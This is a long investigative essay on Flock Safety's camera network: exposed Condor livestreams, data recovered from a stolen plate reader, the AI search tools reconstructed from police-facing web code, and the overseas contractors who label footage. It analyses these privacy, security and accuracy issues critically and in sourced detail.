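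Flock advertises Guardian Mode with the words "Follow Movements Automatically", but says it captures "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". A camera that keeps a man in view as he crosses a car park is tracking him in the ordinary sense of the word. Flock may mean that its software does not join sightings from different cameras into one trail, and nothing reported from the streams contradicts that. The reporters themselves recognised the rollerblader on the second camera. Police can separately search Flock footage for people by description, as 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported.

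The movements on screen required only person detection, and 404 Media did not report any face recognition. Jordan said he had still identified specific individuals from the exposed footage using open-source investigation methods, so the apparent lack of face recognition gave the people filmed limited protection.

Condors may also have recorded vehicles without customers' knowledge. According to van Pelt's *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation*, a police officer asked Flock in August 2025 why Condors were producing vehicle reads. Flock reportedly replied that the reads should not have appeared and that work on features for 2026 had caused them. Van Pelt withheld the emails at his source's request, so readers cannot check the exchange.

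### Flock's explanation

Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), published on 23 December, said that a debugging interface meant only for troubleshooting had been "temporarily accessible" on a very small number of Condors. According to the company, the interface did not allow camera control or access to customer accounts, and it exposed only video comparable to what people can see from a public road. Flock said it had corrected the problem promptly and that no plate readers were affected. In an email to police departments, which WPTV obtained through a records request, Flock added that the units had been part of a standard process for testing compatibility with mobile carriers.

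The testing explanation is plausible, since units taken off Flock's usual private mobile connections for a test could have become reachable while the rest stayed hidden. Van Pelt wrote that Flock had blamed Verizon, but in WPTV's account of the email, Verizon is only one of three carriers given as examples. Testing doesn't explain why the interface had no login, or why cameras in a test were filming the public. As with Motorola's plate readers, the private network seems to have been the only barrier.

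404 Media reported that outsiders could change the cameras' settings, but not that anyone had steered a camera, so Flock's statement that outsiders could not control them may be true in a narrow sense. Slashdot's *What Happened After Security Researchers Found 60 Flock Cameras Livestreaming* quotes Jordan as saying he could also have deleted footage. He did not try, because altering the cameras would have been illegal, so his claim is untested. If he was right, a stranger could have erased police evidence, which would be more serious than steering a camera.

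The comparison with a public road is unconvincing, because a month of recordings can show who returns to a park and when, which someone passing through once wouldn't learn. Jordan told WPTV he could tell that one woman "walks alone on this forest trail at 7 p.m." Most people would consider that sensitive, though Flock said no sensitive information had been accessible.

The company also gave no figures to support calling the problem small and temporary. PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025) noted that Flock did not disclose the total number of affected cameras or the technical details. The relevant comparison for the sixty cameras is with the number of Condors, rather than with all Flock's cameras, of which they are a tiny share. Flock also called the problem isolated, although Gaines had found open maintenance functions on its other devices and the company separately exposed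 training material.

In an email to a Virginia police chief that December, Langley described Flock and its police customers as "under coordinated attack" from activist groups. Flock confirmed in its own statement that the cameras were open, and the critics' motives don't change that.

### Who should have noticed

Flock's sales material encouraged cities to leave maintenance to the company. Flock Safety's *Solar-Powered Condor PTZ* (2025), a sheet included in one city's council papers, promised "We handle all the upkeep" and told buyers they needed "no IT overhead". The product page, Flock Safety's *Video Cameras*, likewise includes maintenance and upgrades in the subscription and promises "no IT headaches". According to Flock, the fault arose during testing and involved a troubleshooting interface, which a customer would have little reason to know about. Flock was therefore mainly responsible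 for noticing it.

Cities could still have done more. Jordan found the cameras from outside with a public search engine, so a city could have hired a specialist to check whether its own were visible. He called cities "too lazy to conduct their own security audit", which is harsh on a small police department that had paid for a maintained service. Asking the vendor for proof of security takes less expertise, but Vero Beach police did not answer WPTV's questions about how they vetted the company.

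A city that discovers such a failure may have little recourse. Berkeley's board reviewed a proposed Flock contract for 16 city-owned Condors, plus plate readers and drones, and found that it capped Flock's total liability at the previous year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. The city could leave early only if Flock went out of business or committed a material breach and failed to repair it within 30 days. Flock could therefore probably keep the contract even if it exposed a camera for months, as long as it fixed the problem within the 30 days. The board asked for a higher cap, financial penalties for unauthorised access, and a right for the city to leave on reasonable notice.

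### Whether anyone had to tell the people filmed

Flock said it had notified affected customers directly, but Van Pelt disputes that it did so proactively. The email that WPTV obtained partly supports him, because Flock rejected Jordan's claims in it and so must have written it after he made them. Flock may still have sent earlier messages to the affected departments.

Flock's public statement does not mention notifying the people in the footage. American breach-notification laws vary by state, but they typically cover records such as a name combined with a Social Security number or a bank account. Video of an unnamed person on a path does not fit that description well, so it is doubtful that most of these laws required a notice. Flock could hardly have written to people whose names it did not have, but a city could have posted a sign beside the path or a notice on its website.

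A man from Dunwoody, a city near Brookhaven, learned from Jordan's video that outsiders had been able to watch the path where he and his wife walked. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026) quotes him as calling this "an unsettling feeling." The video made him concerned about his city's use of Flock. In February 2026, Dunwoody's council postponed a decision on its Flock contract over concerns about data use, according to the Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026).

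## A camera stolen from a roadside in 2026 and what its software recorded

Flock had discounted Gaines's findings partly because, it said, his camera had never gone to a customer. In September 2026, reporters examined data from a plate reader that had been working above a public road. A hacker group calling itself stegan0gram had taken the camera down, and *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) described the group's copy of the camera's data as nearly complete. Cox wrote the article with Dhruv Mehrotra for 404 Media, which published it on 16 September as part of a joint investigation with WIRED. WIRED's version was *Hackers Got Inside a Flock Camera. Its Data Shows How the System Really Works*.

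The copy contained software, activity logs and footage. The software shows what the camera could do, and the logs show what it did on the road, which Gaines could not learn from a camera he kept offline.

### Counting vehicles and images

The logs cover about 21 days over several separate periods. During that time the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated about 1.6 million images, according to passages of the joint article quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). That averages about 2,400 vehicles and 76,000 images a day, or nearly one image a second.

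The reporters said the camera recorded about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on its busiest. The typical figure is well above the average of 2,400 a day, probably because some of the logged periods began or ended partway through a day. The camera also crashed and restarted often, so it may have missed traffic. At 3,300 vehicles a day, it would have reached 50,200 in about 15 full days. The typical figure is therefore a better guide than the average to normal traffic at that spot.

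Dividing the number of images by the number of vehicles gives a mean of about 32 images per vehicle. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) puts the typical number at about 28. The mean is higher because some vehicles triggered more than 100 images, and a few very high counts raise a mean without changing the typical number. For example, if 95 of every 100 vehicles produced 28 images each and the other five produced 108 each, the mean would be 32. A car waiting in traffic in front of the camera could plausibly account for one of the high counts.

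Even the typical figure is more than twice the burst of six to twelve frames that Jalopnik had described. Flock's cameras therefore probably take more pictures than the company's count of plate scans, which is over 20 billion a month. Most of those pictures may never leave the camera, because it selects the useful frames before sending anything.

According to its logs, the camera generated 1.6 million images over the three weeks, and many of them were probably gone by the time the hackers had the device. *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, an article for Fox Business (Sinkewicz, 2026), wrongly gave 1.6 million as the number of images the hackers had extracted.

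The files the hackers could open included 27,321 silent video clips, each one or two seconds long, for a total of roughly 8 to 15 hours. The clips are separate from the bursts of higher-resolution still images. In its May 2025 security alert, Flock Safety had described its plate readers as recording still images of vehicles. A city that relied on that description would have had no reason to ask how long the cameras keep video.

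### The division of work between camera and server

The stolen camera had a processor similar to those in mid-range phones and ran about 20 apps built by Flock, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026). Its software searched each image for vehicles, plates, bicycles and people. It then selected the useful frames, cropped them and sent them over a mobile connection. TechSpot reported that Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify the vehicles' characteristics.

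Detecting a plate is simpler than reading one, because the camera only has to mark the part of the picture that looks like a plate, without recognising any letters. Detecting plates at the roadside means that a solar-powered camera does not have to send tens of thousands of full pictures a day over a mobile network.

Stanley's paper for the ACLU was therefore right that the camera itself selects what to transmit, and Flock's handout to one city appears to have been right that the servers read the plates.

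The evidence about the servers is weaker, because the reporters had only the camera. Much of the camera's storage also remained encrypted and could contain software that nobody outside Flock has seen. But Flock had no obvious reason to mislead the city about where it reads plates, so what it told the city is probably correct. If plates are read on the servers, a person who takes a camera apart cannot measure how often Flock misreads them. The search tools that police use also run on the servers, and outsiders learned about those tools from web code.

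The camera was also working poorly, according to its logs. They contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution pictures when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and restarts. Some pictures may have been lost. If other cameras have the same faults, investigators should be careful about treating a missing record as proof that a car did not pass. A city that rents its cameras as a maintained service might never learn of such faults unless the company tells it.

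### People, stickers and faces

When the camera's software detects a person, it records the person's position in the image and a confidence score for the detection, neither of which identifies the person.

Tests on the recovered clips found people in 11 of them, all riding motorcycles. If the tests covered every clip, that is about one clip in 2,500. The low number makes sense for a camera aimed at a road, where motorcyclists are in plain view but most other people are behind glass. The result is good evidence that this camera captured few pedestrians on video, but the same software might record many more people through a camera that also covered a pavement or a crossing.

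Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects* says of the company's plate readers, "It captures vehicles. Not people." That is wrong as a description of the software, which detects people and logs where it finds them. The statement follows a list of things Flock says it does not collect, such as biometric data and information about the driver, so it may mean only that the camera does not identify anyone. Nothing in the recovered files contradicts that narrower claim, but a resident reading the page would probably take it more broadly.

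Some headlines instead overstated the finding. In *Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) treated it as evidence of tracking. Tracking would require the system to link one sighting of a person to the next, and the published findings from this camera do not show that. Arntz argued more convincingly that repeated sightings of a car's plate can reveal where its driver lives, works, worships or sees a doctor, so anyone who knows whose car it is can follow the person.

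That has already happened to police officers. According to Arntz, the police union in Washington, D.C., said it had learned in July that internal investigators were using Flock's plate-reader data to track officers without their knowledge. The department defended the practice as appropriate in misconduct cases, and the dispute is going to arbitration. The investigators could look up the officers' vehicles, so they did not need software that detects people.

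According to TechSpot, the camera's plate detector sometimes mistook stickers and other decorations for plates, and in one case it marked a US flag on a motorcycle's luggage. These mistakes are less serious than misreading a real plate, because the server still has to find a plate number in the cropped picture before it can match a number to a hot list. Flock's vehicle fingerprint already includes bumper stickers, so the company would hold some of these details even if the detector made no mistakes.

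The reporters found no evidence that the camera was actively using face recognition. Flock Safety's *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion* also says that its plate readers do not use it. This agreement is some evidence that the company's statement is true, because the people who took the camera were hostile to the company and would have had good reason to publicise a face-matching program. But the finding covers only the parts of one camera that outsiders could open. Software on a server could in principle analyse faces in pictures after the camera had sent them.

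### What Flock had said about stored footage

Flock Safety had told the public that its cameras encrypt footage and keep it only briefly. In *Data Privacy and Access* (2019), the company wrote that all footage is encrypted "throughout its entire lifecycle, from on-device to storage in the cloud". The City of Westfield, Indiana, told residents in its *About Flock Safety ALPR Privacy and Ethics Factsheet* that a camera holds data only until it uploads it, then deletes it automatically.

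The hackers found that several parts of the camera's storage were unencrypted. Much of the footage was in an encrypted part, but the camera also stored a key that unlocked it. A roadside camera has to open its own storage without anyone typing in a password, so it needs some way to use a key. Device makers commonly keep the key in a protected area of the processor, which can use it without revealing it.

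Flock's statement may therefore have been literally true of the footage, but the encryption still failed to protect it from people who had the camera. The encryption worked better elsewhere on the device, where the hackers could not open much of the most sensitive storage, according to the joint analysis.

The number of clips, 27,321, is the best evidence of how long the camera kept footage. If the camera saved one clip per vehicle, that would be about eight days of typical traffic, or about six days at the busiest rate in the logs. If it saved several clips of each vehicle, the period would be shorter. The errors about full storage suggest that the camera was not clearing old material fast enough.

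A more innocent explanation is that a weak mobile signal could have left the camera with a backlog of unsent footage. The Westfield factsheet's promise of removal applies only after upload. But a thief could still have obtained the footage, contrary to Flock's assurance of May 2025. Gaines and Jordan had already cast doubt on that assurance with results from second-hand devices. Now that a camera in service has produced the same kind of result, the assurance is no longer credible for the models concerned.

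Flock's reply to the investigation did not address most of this. The company warned that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, and said it had received no report through its disclosure process and lacked the detail to assess the claims. The warning is correct but irrelevant to whether the footage was protected. The complaint about disclosure is fairer, because the hackers bypassed the process that gives manufacturers time to fix flaws.

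Six days after the articles appeared, the company published its summary of the Bishop Fox test. Castaldo wrote in the summary that Secure Boot had solved the problem of thieves reaching a "limited" number of images on older cameras. He did not mention the investigation. More than 27,000 video clips is hard to call "limited", although he may have meant only still images. Secure Boot can block some ways into a device, but it does not itself encrypt anything. Castaldo gave no date for the update and did not discuss where the cameras store their keys, so it is unclear whether the stolen camera had the update or how much it would have helped.

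He did say that nobody had ever reached Flock's cloud through one of these devices. The outside expert in Sinkewicz's article, who used to work on cybercrime for the Secret Service, also said that the hackers had not breached the cloud. This is an important limit on the damage, because the cloud holds searchable records from the whole network, while the thieves obtained only what one camera had seen on one road.

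### Micah Lee's analysis of the software

Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, separately analysed the camera's software. *Surveillance Camera Security?* (List, 2026), a short article on the hardware site Hackaday, reports two of the main findings. The camera ran Android 8.1, which dates from 2017, and its software contained a built-in secret for connecting to Flock's systems.

List wrote that none of the known flaws in that version of Android had been patched on the camera. That conflicts with Castaldo's statement that Flock writes its own patches for the old system. The version number alone isn't enough to settle the matter, but a copy of the software could help, since a specialist can check it for particular patches.

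The stolen camera was probably one of Flock's first-generation Falcons or a close relative, since it ran an old version of Android and Castaldo has said that those Falcons run Android 8.1. Newer models may store footage differently and protect it better. The camera also recorded fewer vehicles than average, with 3,300 on a typical day against about 5,500 scans per camera across the network, although the company may count scans differently.

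List wrote in Hackaday that anyone could use the built-in secret to get information from any Flock camera, but Lee had only presumed that it would work for other cameras. He had not tested it, which would have meant connecting to Flock's live systems without permission. List's claim is plausible, because Gaines had found secrets in Flock's apps that every device with the same version was likely to share. But it remains unproven that this secret gave access to anything beyond the stolen camera, and Flock may have withdrawn it since.

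Lee and the two newsrooms all relied on data from the hackers, so their analyses are not as independent as tests of three different cameras would be. If the hackers had altered a file, it could have misled everyone who studied it. That seems unlikely, because Flock did not call the files fake in its reported reply, and Castaldo confirmed in his own posts that the company has cameras running Android 8.1 and that thieves had been able to reach images on older cameras.

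### Reporting from stolen files

The hackers who took the camera are in a different legal position from the people who wrote about it. Taking a camera is theft, whatever the thief hopes to reveal. The copyright exemption for security research would not protect the hackers, because they had stolen the device.

Reporters have much stronger protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania radio host who had broadcast a phone call about a teachers' pay dispute that an unknown person had recorded illegally. The court ruled that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because the host had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had used it to report on a matter of public concern. An older appeals court decision, *Pearson v. Dodd* (1969), is closer to the camera theft. Two newspaper columnists had received copies of documents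 that they knew aides had taken from a senator's office. The court still held that the columnists were not liable for invading the senator's privacy or taking his property.

Neither decision gives journalists complete freedom. Two justices in the *Bartnicki* majority wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow and that the privacy of the people recorded still mattered. A reporter who asks for a theft or helps with one can lose the protection. According to the published accounts, the hackers took the camera on their own and then shared the files. How well Flock's cameras protect footage of the public is a matter of public concern. The newsrooms' legal position therefore looks strong, though it would be weaker if they published footage of identifiable drivers, who have done nothing newsworthy.

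The ethical case depends partly on whether reporters could have learned the same things openly. The US-based Society of Professional Journalists advises its members to use secretive methods only when open ones will not produce information vital to the public. It also reminds them that legal access to information does not by itself justify publishing it. Open methods had not worked well with Flock, which had turned IPVM away and forbids its customers to reverse-engineer the software.

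The one lawful route was through the company. In his March 2026 post, Castaldo invited customers to contact Flock if they wanted to carry out an authorised security assessment of its products. A city could have used that offer to learn how much footage its cameras hold. But customers have to arrange the test with Flock, and residents might never see the results. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office reported no issues in the only such check that Flock had publicised. An examination outside Flock's control was more likely to reveal facts that contradicted its public statements.

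The strongest objection is that coverage rewards the theft. The hackers said they were publishing their method so that others could copy it, and a long article in a national magazine may encourage imitators. If more cameras were stolen, cities would lose equipment that sometimes helps police find missing people and violent suspects. Anonymous groups would also hold more footage of ordinary drivers, which would hardly help those who object to Flock recording their cars.

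Most of these harms come from taking cameras and circulating the raw files, and reporters can avoid doing both. The findings most useful to the public are totals, descriptions of the software, and comparisons with what the company had said, all of which a newsroom can publish without showing anyone's plate. The joint investigation was justified on that basis, because it corrected claims that cities had relied on when they bought the cameras, but releasing the footage itself is much harder to justify.

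Reporters who receive stolen files also have to decide what to tell the manufacturer. Customers are safer if the company can replace an exposed secret before the public hears about it. A request for comment can give the company that chance if it includes enough detail to act on. Flock said it had not received that much detail.

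## Web code that showed Flock's AI search tools for police

The stolen camera could reveal little about how police search Flock's records, because the search tools run mainly on the company's servers. But part of each tool has to run in the officer's web browser, and WIRED used that code to reconstruct two of them. In August 2026 it reconstructed an AI system that looks for patterns in how people drive. Around the start of September it reconstructed a search page that can monitor video cameras for anyone who fits a written description.

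### What browser code can prove

A web application is split between a server and the user's browser. The server stores the data and does most of the processing. The browser draws the page, using code that specifies which menus to show, what data to request from the server and how to lay out the results. A company can keep its server software private, but it has to send the browser code to anyone who loads the page. Developers often bundle the code for many pages together to make an application run quickly, so a login page may deliver code for features that only a logged-in user can open. That code can reveal how the tools are designed, even though a password still protects the records.

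WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron worked from files exposed through Flock's login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. WIRED reported that there were more than 450 files. Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* explained that the reporters and an independent security researcher who uses the pseudonym Buchodi built a mock-up of the tool's interface without access to the tool itself.

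Such files are good evidence of what the designers intended. A menu shows which features they planned, and a prewritten prompt shows what they expected officers to ask. The requests that a page sends show what kinds of data the server is supposed to look up. If the page has a place for a driver's relatives, the designers expected the server to return that information.

The files are much weaker evidence of what happens in practice. The Next Web reported that they did not contain the AI model's underlying instructions or the checks that Flock's servers apply. The instructions might make the model refuse some requests, and the servers might reject a search that the page appears to allow. Browser code also can't show how often officers use a feature or how often its answers are wrong, and it may include functions that the company later drops. Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described,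 so the reconstruction is probably accurate about the design.

### What OS Investigate was built to do

Flock first called the system Nightshift and now calls it OS Investigate. An officer types a request in ordinary language, and the system gathers the records needed to answer it. Kresak (2026) reports in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*, an article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, that the code listed 45 functions for this, drawing on plate scans, arrest records, case files and 911 dispatch logs. The system can also draw on ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can link a plate to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

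The tool came with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers could edit before submitting. Many were for ordinary police work, such as finding which vehicles had been near a given plate. But 19 were about patterns, and 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. For those, an officer supplied a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the system returned the people or vehicles that matched.

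One prompt flagged vehicles that had visited three or more shops in three days. Another started with people arrested more than twice in two years, mapped their homes and called for a detailed "workup" on three of those people. It used police records to choose whom to investigate, without requiring any suspicion of a later offence.

### How strangers can become "associates"

One function lists a driver's "associates", ranked by how often their vehicles pass the same cameras within two minutes of the driver's. Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities*, from about 2021, described an early version called convoy analysis. Car thieves might drive to a theft in one car and leave in two, so a police search on the stolen car's plate could reveal the car they arrived in.

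People who have never met also drive the same roads at the same times. The camera stolen in 2026 recorded about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day, or a little over two a minute. A window of two minutes either side of one car would include about nine others on average, and more at rush hour. The software has to rely on repeated sightings to tell companions from strangers, but commuters also repeat the same journey every working day.

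Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, live in the same suburb and work in the same business park. Each passes the same four cameras every morning, reaching the first at a random moment between 7.35 and 7.45. The chance that they arrive more than two minutes apart is (8/10)², or 64 per cent, so the chance that they arrive within two minutes of each other is 36 per cent. In thirty days of records, which might cover 21 working days, this would happen on about eight mornings. If the gap between them stays the same along the route, the cameras would record them together about 30 times.

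Suppose Ana is a burglar, and her accomplice followed her past the same four cameras on two nights. That makes only eight shared sightings, so a simple ranking would put Ben, who doesn't know Ana, well above the accomplice the police want.

A ten-second window and a five-minute window give very different results for the same example. These are the default and maximum settings in i2 Group's *Convoy Analysis*, the manual for another company's software.

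| Window | Mornings on which Ana and Ben match, out of 21 | Shared sightings at four cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Less than 1 | About 3 |
| 2 minutes | About 8 | About 30 |
| 5 minutes | About 16 | About 63 |

A narrow window would rank Ben below the accomplice, but it would also miss accomplices who keep their distance or get separated at a traffic light. A better method would estimate how many shared sightings two people's routines would produce by chance, and rank only by the sightings above that number. Flock's servers may do something like this, but the browser code cannot show whether they do.

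Gizmodo reported that the system filters out buses, articulated lorries, trailers and vans owned by businesses. This deals with part of the problem, because many of these vehicles follow regular routes and would otherwise crowd the results. The filter does not help commuters in private cars, and it concentrates the search on private drivers.

A detective who looked at the times could soon guess that Ben was a commuter. But the result may show Ben's name and address under the word "associate", which suggests a relationship that nobody has established. A Flock Safety brochure in one Texas town's council papers went further, offering convoy analysis as a way to identify "associate suspect vehicles". That wording already labels the second vehicle as suspect because of where and when it was driven.

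### How the tool finds "witnesses"

Another prewritten prompt is for finding likely witnesses "based on vehicles most seen in" a neighbourhood. The officer fills in the neighbourhood and the hours of the day, and the suggested period is the last 14 days. The system would count how often each vehicle passed the cameras there during those hours and list those that passed most often.

This could help police find witnesses, because a person who drives down a street at eleven every night is more likely than most to have been there at eleven on the night of a shooting, and may notice if something is out of place. The method could help most when police don't know exactly when a crime took place. If they do know, searching for vehicles that passed at that time would be more direct, because a regular visitor may have stayed at home that night.

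However, an officer can submit the prompt without entering a crime or any other incident, as Engadget noted in *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. The result is then a list of the people who spend the most time in a place. Most would be residents, their relatives, carers and people who work nearby. A search drawn around a clinic or a place of worship could list its regular visitors. Flock's servers might block such a search, but WIRED's reporting on the code doesn't establish that they would.

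Flock's recent privacy changes would limit this search more than some others. In a city that adopted the seven-day retention period the company began recommending in August, a search of the last 14 days would cover only the most recent week. The prompt would still work, but it would be harder to tell a regular visitor from someone who had passed a few times.

### Watching for a description

WIRED's second reconstruction used code that Flock delivers to police officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, the page offers searches by vehicle type, colour and features, and a "free form" option that accepts almost any description. Searching for anything that passes through the frame requires a video camera, such as a Condor, not a plate reader. 404 Media found in search logs that officers have already run such searches for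 people.

The newer discovery was an "AI-powered watch list". An officer marks part of a city, and the system monitors the video cameras there until someone appears who matches a written description, such as TechRadar's example, "person wearing scrubs". This works much like a hot list, except that a plate number normally belongs to one vehicle, while a description may fit hundreds of people. Near a hospital, "person wearing scrubs" would match much of the staff.

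The function can help police find a particular person without face recognition. A distinctive coat may be enough to pick someone out on a quiet street, and an officer who receives the alert can go there and ask the person's name.

The page warns officers that the AI can make mistakes, and it blocks some search terms, including ones related to race, ethnicity and religion. Before using the tool, officers must accept an agreement that begins "You are responsible for your searches" and states that Flock records all queries for security and auditing.

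The warning about mistakes is true but not very useful, because TechRadar found no real way for an officer to judge how inaccurate a result might be. Officers would treat an alert differently if they knew that nine in ten were wrong rather than one in ten. They can rate results for relevance and accuracy, and the system uses the ratings to refine what it shows. That may improve matches to a description, but an officer looking at a picture can confirm only that someone is wearing scrubs, not that this is the person the police want.

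The blocked terms are a more practical safeguard, similar to one Flock had promised earlier. When it introduced free-form vehicle searches in *The Future of Investigations* (2025), Flock Safety said that a content moderation policy would keep searches to objective criteria. But some of the logged searches that 404 Media reviewed mentioned a person's race, so the blocks either came later or did not catch everything.

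### What the company says its technology cannot do

Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, an undated page of answers for the public, says that "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." It also says that searches are based on vehicle characteristics, not identity, and that the system is "built for cases, not for watching people".

The statement about recognition is the best supported. It follows a denial that Flock's cameras use face recognition, and reportedly neither reconstruction found any. The claim about identification is much harder to reconcile with OS Investigate, which was designed to attach a name and home address to a plate. One of its prompts also starts from people's arrest records, which have nothing to do with a vehicle's characteristics.

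Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance* argues that its plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people", because each takes a picture at a single point in time. This is true of one camera, but when software puts pictures from many cameras in order, they form a record of a journey, with gaps. BGR noted that Flock's own website quotes a police major describing how officers had "tracked them across the city", referring to vehicles. Noel Pichardo, a former police officer who reviewed the material for WIRED, found it hard to see how anyone could deny that Flock "literally tracks people".

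Flock replied that OS Investigate is separate from its plate-reader technology and helps investigators "work across information their agencies already have access to". Paris Lewbel, a Flock spokesperson, told WIRED that the company was still developing the tool with a small group of law enforcement partners and its capabilities might change before a wider release.

The reply is partly convincing, because a product in testing may never go on general sale in the form WIRED described, and a city that rents plate readers has not necessarily bought this product. Flock's statement could be accurate if the company meant only its cameras. However, the statement refers to "Flock", not to its cameras, and a resident would reasonably take it to cover whatever the company does with the pictures.

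The products are also less separate than the reply suggests. OS Investigate searches the records that plate readers collect, so a driver cannot choose to be subject to only one of them. Flock already sells some of the same search tools with its plate readers. Flock Safety's *Enhanced LPR* offers police Convoy Search, which finds vehicles that travel together, and Multi-Geo Search, which finds vehicles seen in several places.

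Agencies could not combine this information so easily before, even if they already had access to it. An officer who had to check plate scans, arrest records and an identity database separately would have spent time on each person, and would usually have needed a reason to start. A tool that searches all three from a one-sentence request removes much of that practical limit.

### From looking up suspects to generating them

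Flock moved towards this kind of search in stages. Convoy analysis started from a plate police already had. The multi-location search introduced with it needed no plate, but an officer had to know or suspect that incidents in different places were connected. In February 2025, Flock announced alerts for plates that had appeared on more than one vehicle and for "suspect vehicles" detected in several states. That August it announced a tool that let police search records and images in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). With OS Investigate, an officer could start a search without a specific vehicle or crime to investigate.

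Other plate-reader vendors advertise similar tools, including convoy analysis and predictions of where a vehicle is likely to go next, according to a primer by NACDL, the association of American criminal defence lawyers.

The ACLU objected to this trend a year before WIRED's reports. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, argued that Flock had gone beyond helping police investigate people they suspected and was using its cameras "to generate suspicion itself". The argument was then partly inferred from marketing. The multi-state alerts, for example, concerned "suspect vehicles", which might have meant vehicles that police were already looking for. The 14 prompts that need no plate, name or description support the argument much more strongly.

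Stanley also asked whether any pattern of movement is typical of criminals without also being common among innocent people. The answer depends on how rare the pattern is among innocent people. Suppose five cars used by shoplifters and 10,000 other cars visit a shopping district over three days, and all five shoplifters' cars stop at three or more shops. If 3 per cent of the other cars do the same, the search returns 305 cars, of which 300 belong to people who were just shopping. If only 0.3 per cent do, it returns 35 cars, one in seven of which was used by shoplifters. A list of 35 might be worth a detective's time, but a list of 305 would mostly lead police to investigate innocent shoppers.

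The alert for plates on more than one vehicle is easier to defend because two cars should not normally carry the same plate within a month. A match often points to a stolen plate, although it can also come from a misreading or a lawful transfer. Visiting several shops or driving often through a neighbourhood does not suggest any particular offence. Stanley added that software trained on past criminal records could treat people from heavily policed neighbourhoods as more suspicious. No reported evidence shows that OS Investigate does this, but its prompt about repeated arrests would direct attention to the people police have arrested most and the places where they live.

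The way an officer words a request can bias the answer. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, told WIRED that asking an AI system whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce a different answer from telling it to find some. The second wording assumes there are patterns to find, like a leading question. Alex Marthews of Restore The Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, told Kresak that police were not getting in-depth training in how to challenge an AI system's findings.

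Police can point to cases in which linking vehicles helped. In Dunwoody, Georgia, a federal agency warned a detective about a planned jewellery robbery, and Flock's cameras showed a second, previously unknown vehicle travelling with the suspects' car, according to Flock Safety's *Dunwoody Detective Utilizes Flock Data to Prevent Potentially Dangerous Heist* (2024). In Colorado, detectives investigating a wave of car break-ins found a dozen of them before the owners did, according to Vail Daily's *Avon Police tailed car break-ins closely using Flock system*. The Avon police chief said the benefits outweighed concerns about mass surveillance.

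Speed also matters when suspects cross state lines. NewsRadio 92.3 reported on a burglary ring that allegedly drove rented vehicles from Houston to Florida and broke into a restaurant safe. Police arrested five people in several states. Tommi Lyter, chief deputy in Escambia County, said his office could not have solved the case as quickly without plate readers.

These are good arguments for following up a known crime or a specific tip, as each of the investigations did, but they do little to justify searches that begin with neither. An anonymous serving officer told WIRED that the witness search was "slightly uncomfortable", but that police needed every tool available. Buchodi, who helped to reconstruct the system, thought it might be quite useful to investigators but also flag a lot of innocent activity. Flock could help to settle the question by publishing how many people its test agencies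 investigated because of a pattern search, and how many of those people had committed a crime.

Flock also says, on a page about its plate readers, that its results are only leads for investigators "to assess alongside other evidence". That is the right standard for a search of this kind, but its effect depends on what police do before they have the other evidence. An officer may visit a supposed associate's home or question their employer just to check the lead.

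Pattern searches are also harder to audit. OS Investigate has a form for entering a reason, but Gizmodo reported that the form did not appear to require any particular length or detail. The server might still reject an empty reason. Flock has said that it will require case codes on searches by the end of 2026. A case code would tie each search to an investigation, but it would not show whether everyone the search returned was connected to the case.

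The usual search log has another weakness here, because it records what the officer entered. If an officer looks up a plate, a driver or auditor with an unredacted copy of the log can find it. But when an officer asks for the vehicles most often seen in a neighbourhood, their plates appear only in the results. Unless Flock also keeps the results and lets auditors see them, a person the system identified as a witness or an associate could search every published log and find no record of it.

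## Who at the company sees the footage: contract labellers, sales staff and a test police account

Cities keep search logs mainly to check on police officers, but people who work for Flock also see the pictures. Some are contractors who label images to train the company's software. Sales staff have also opened a customer's cameras to show the product to other police departments.

### Why machine vision needs people

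Machine vision software learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. A worker might draw a box around the plate in a picture, type out its characters, and note that the vehicle is a blue Ford pickup. During training, a program compares the software's guesses with these labels and adjusts the software so that it makes fewer mistakes. Developers keep some labelled pictures out of the training and later check the software's guesses against those labels to measure how often it is wrong.

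The work continues after a product goes on sale. Tesla's Cybertruck looked so unlike earlier vehicles that Flock had to build a new algorithm to identify it, according to *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (2026) by Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer. Pictures from real roads are especially useful for such work because they include the rain, glare and dirty plates the software must handle.

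### The labellers in the Philippines

In 2025, tipsters pointed reporters to an online panel that Flock had accidentally left open, which showed figures on its labellers' work. Flock had also exposed the labellers' training material, which contained instructions for reviewing and categorising footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that the company found workers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and was using workers in the Philippines.

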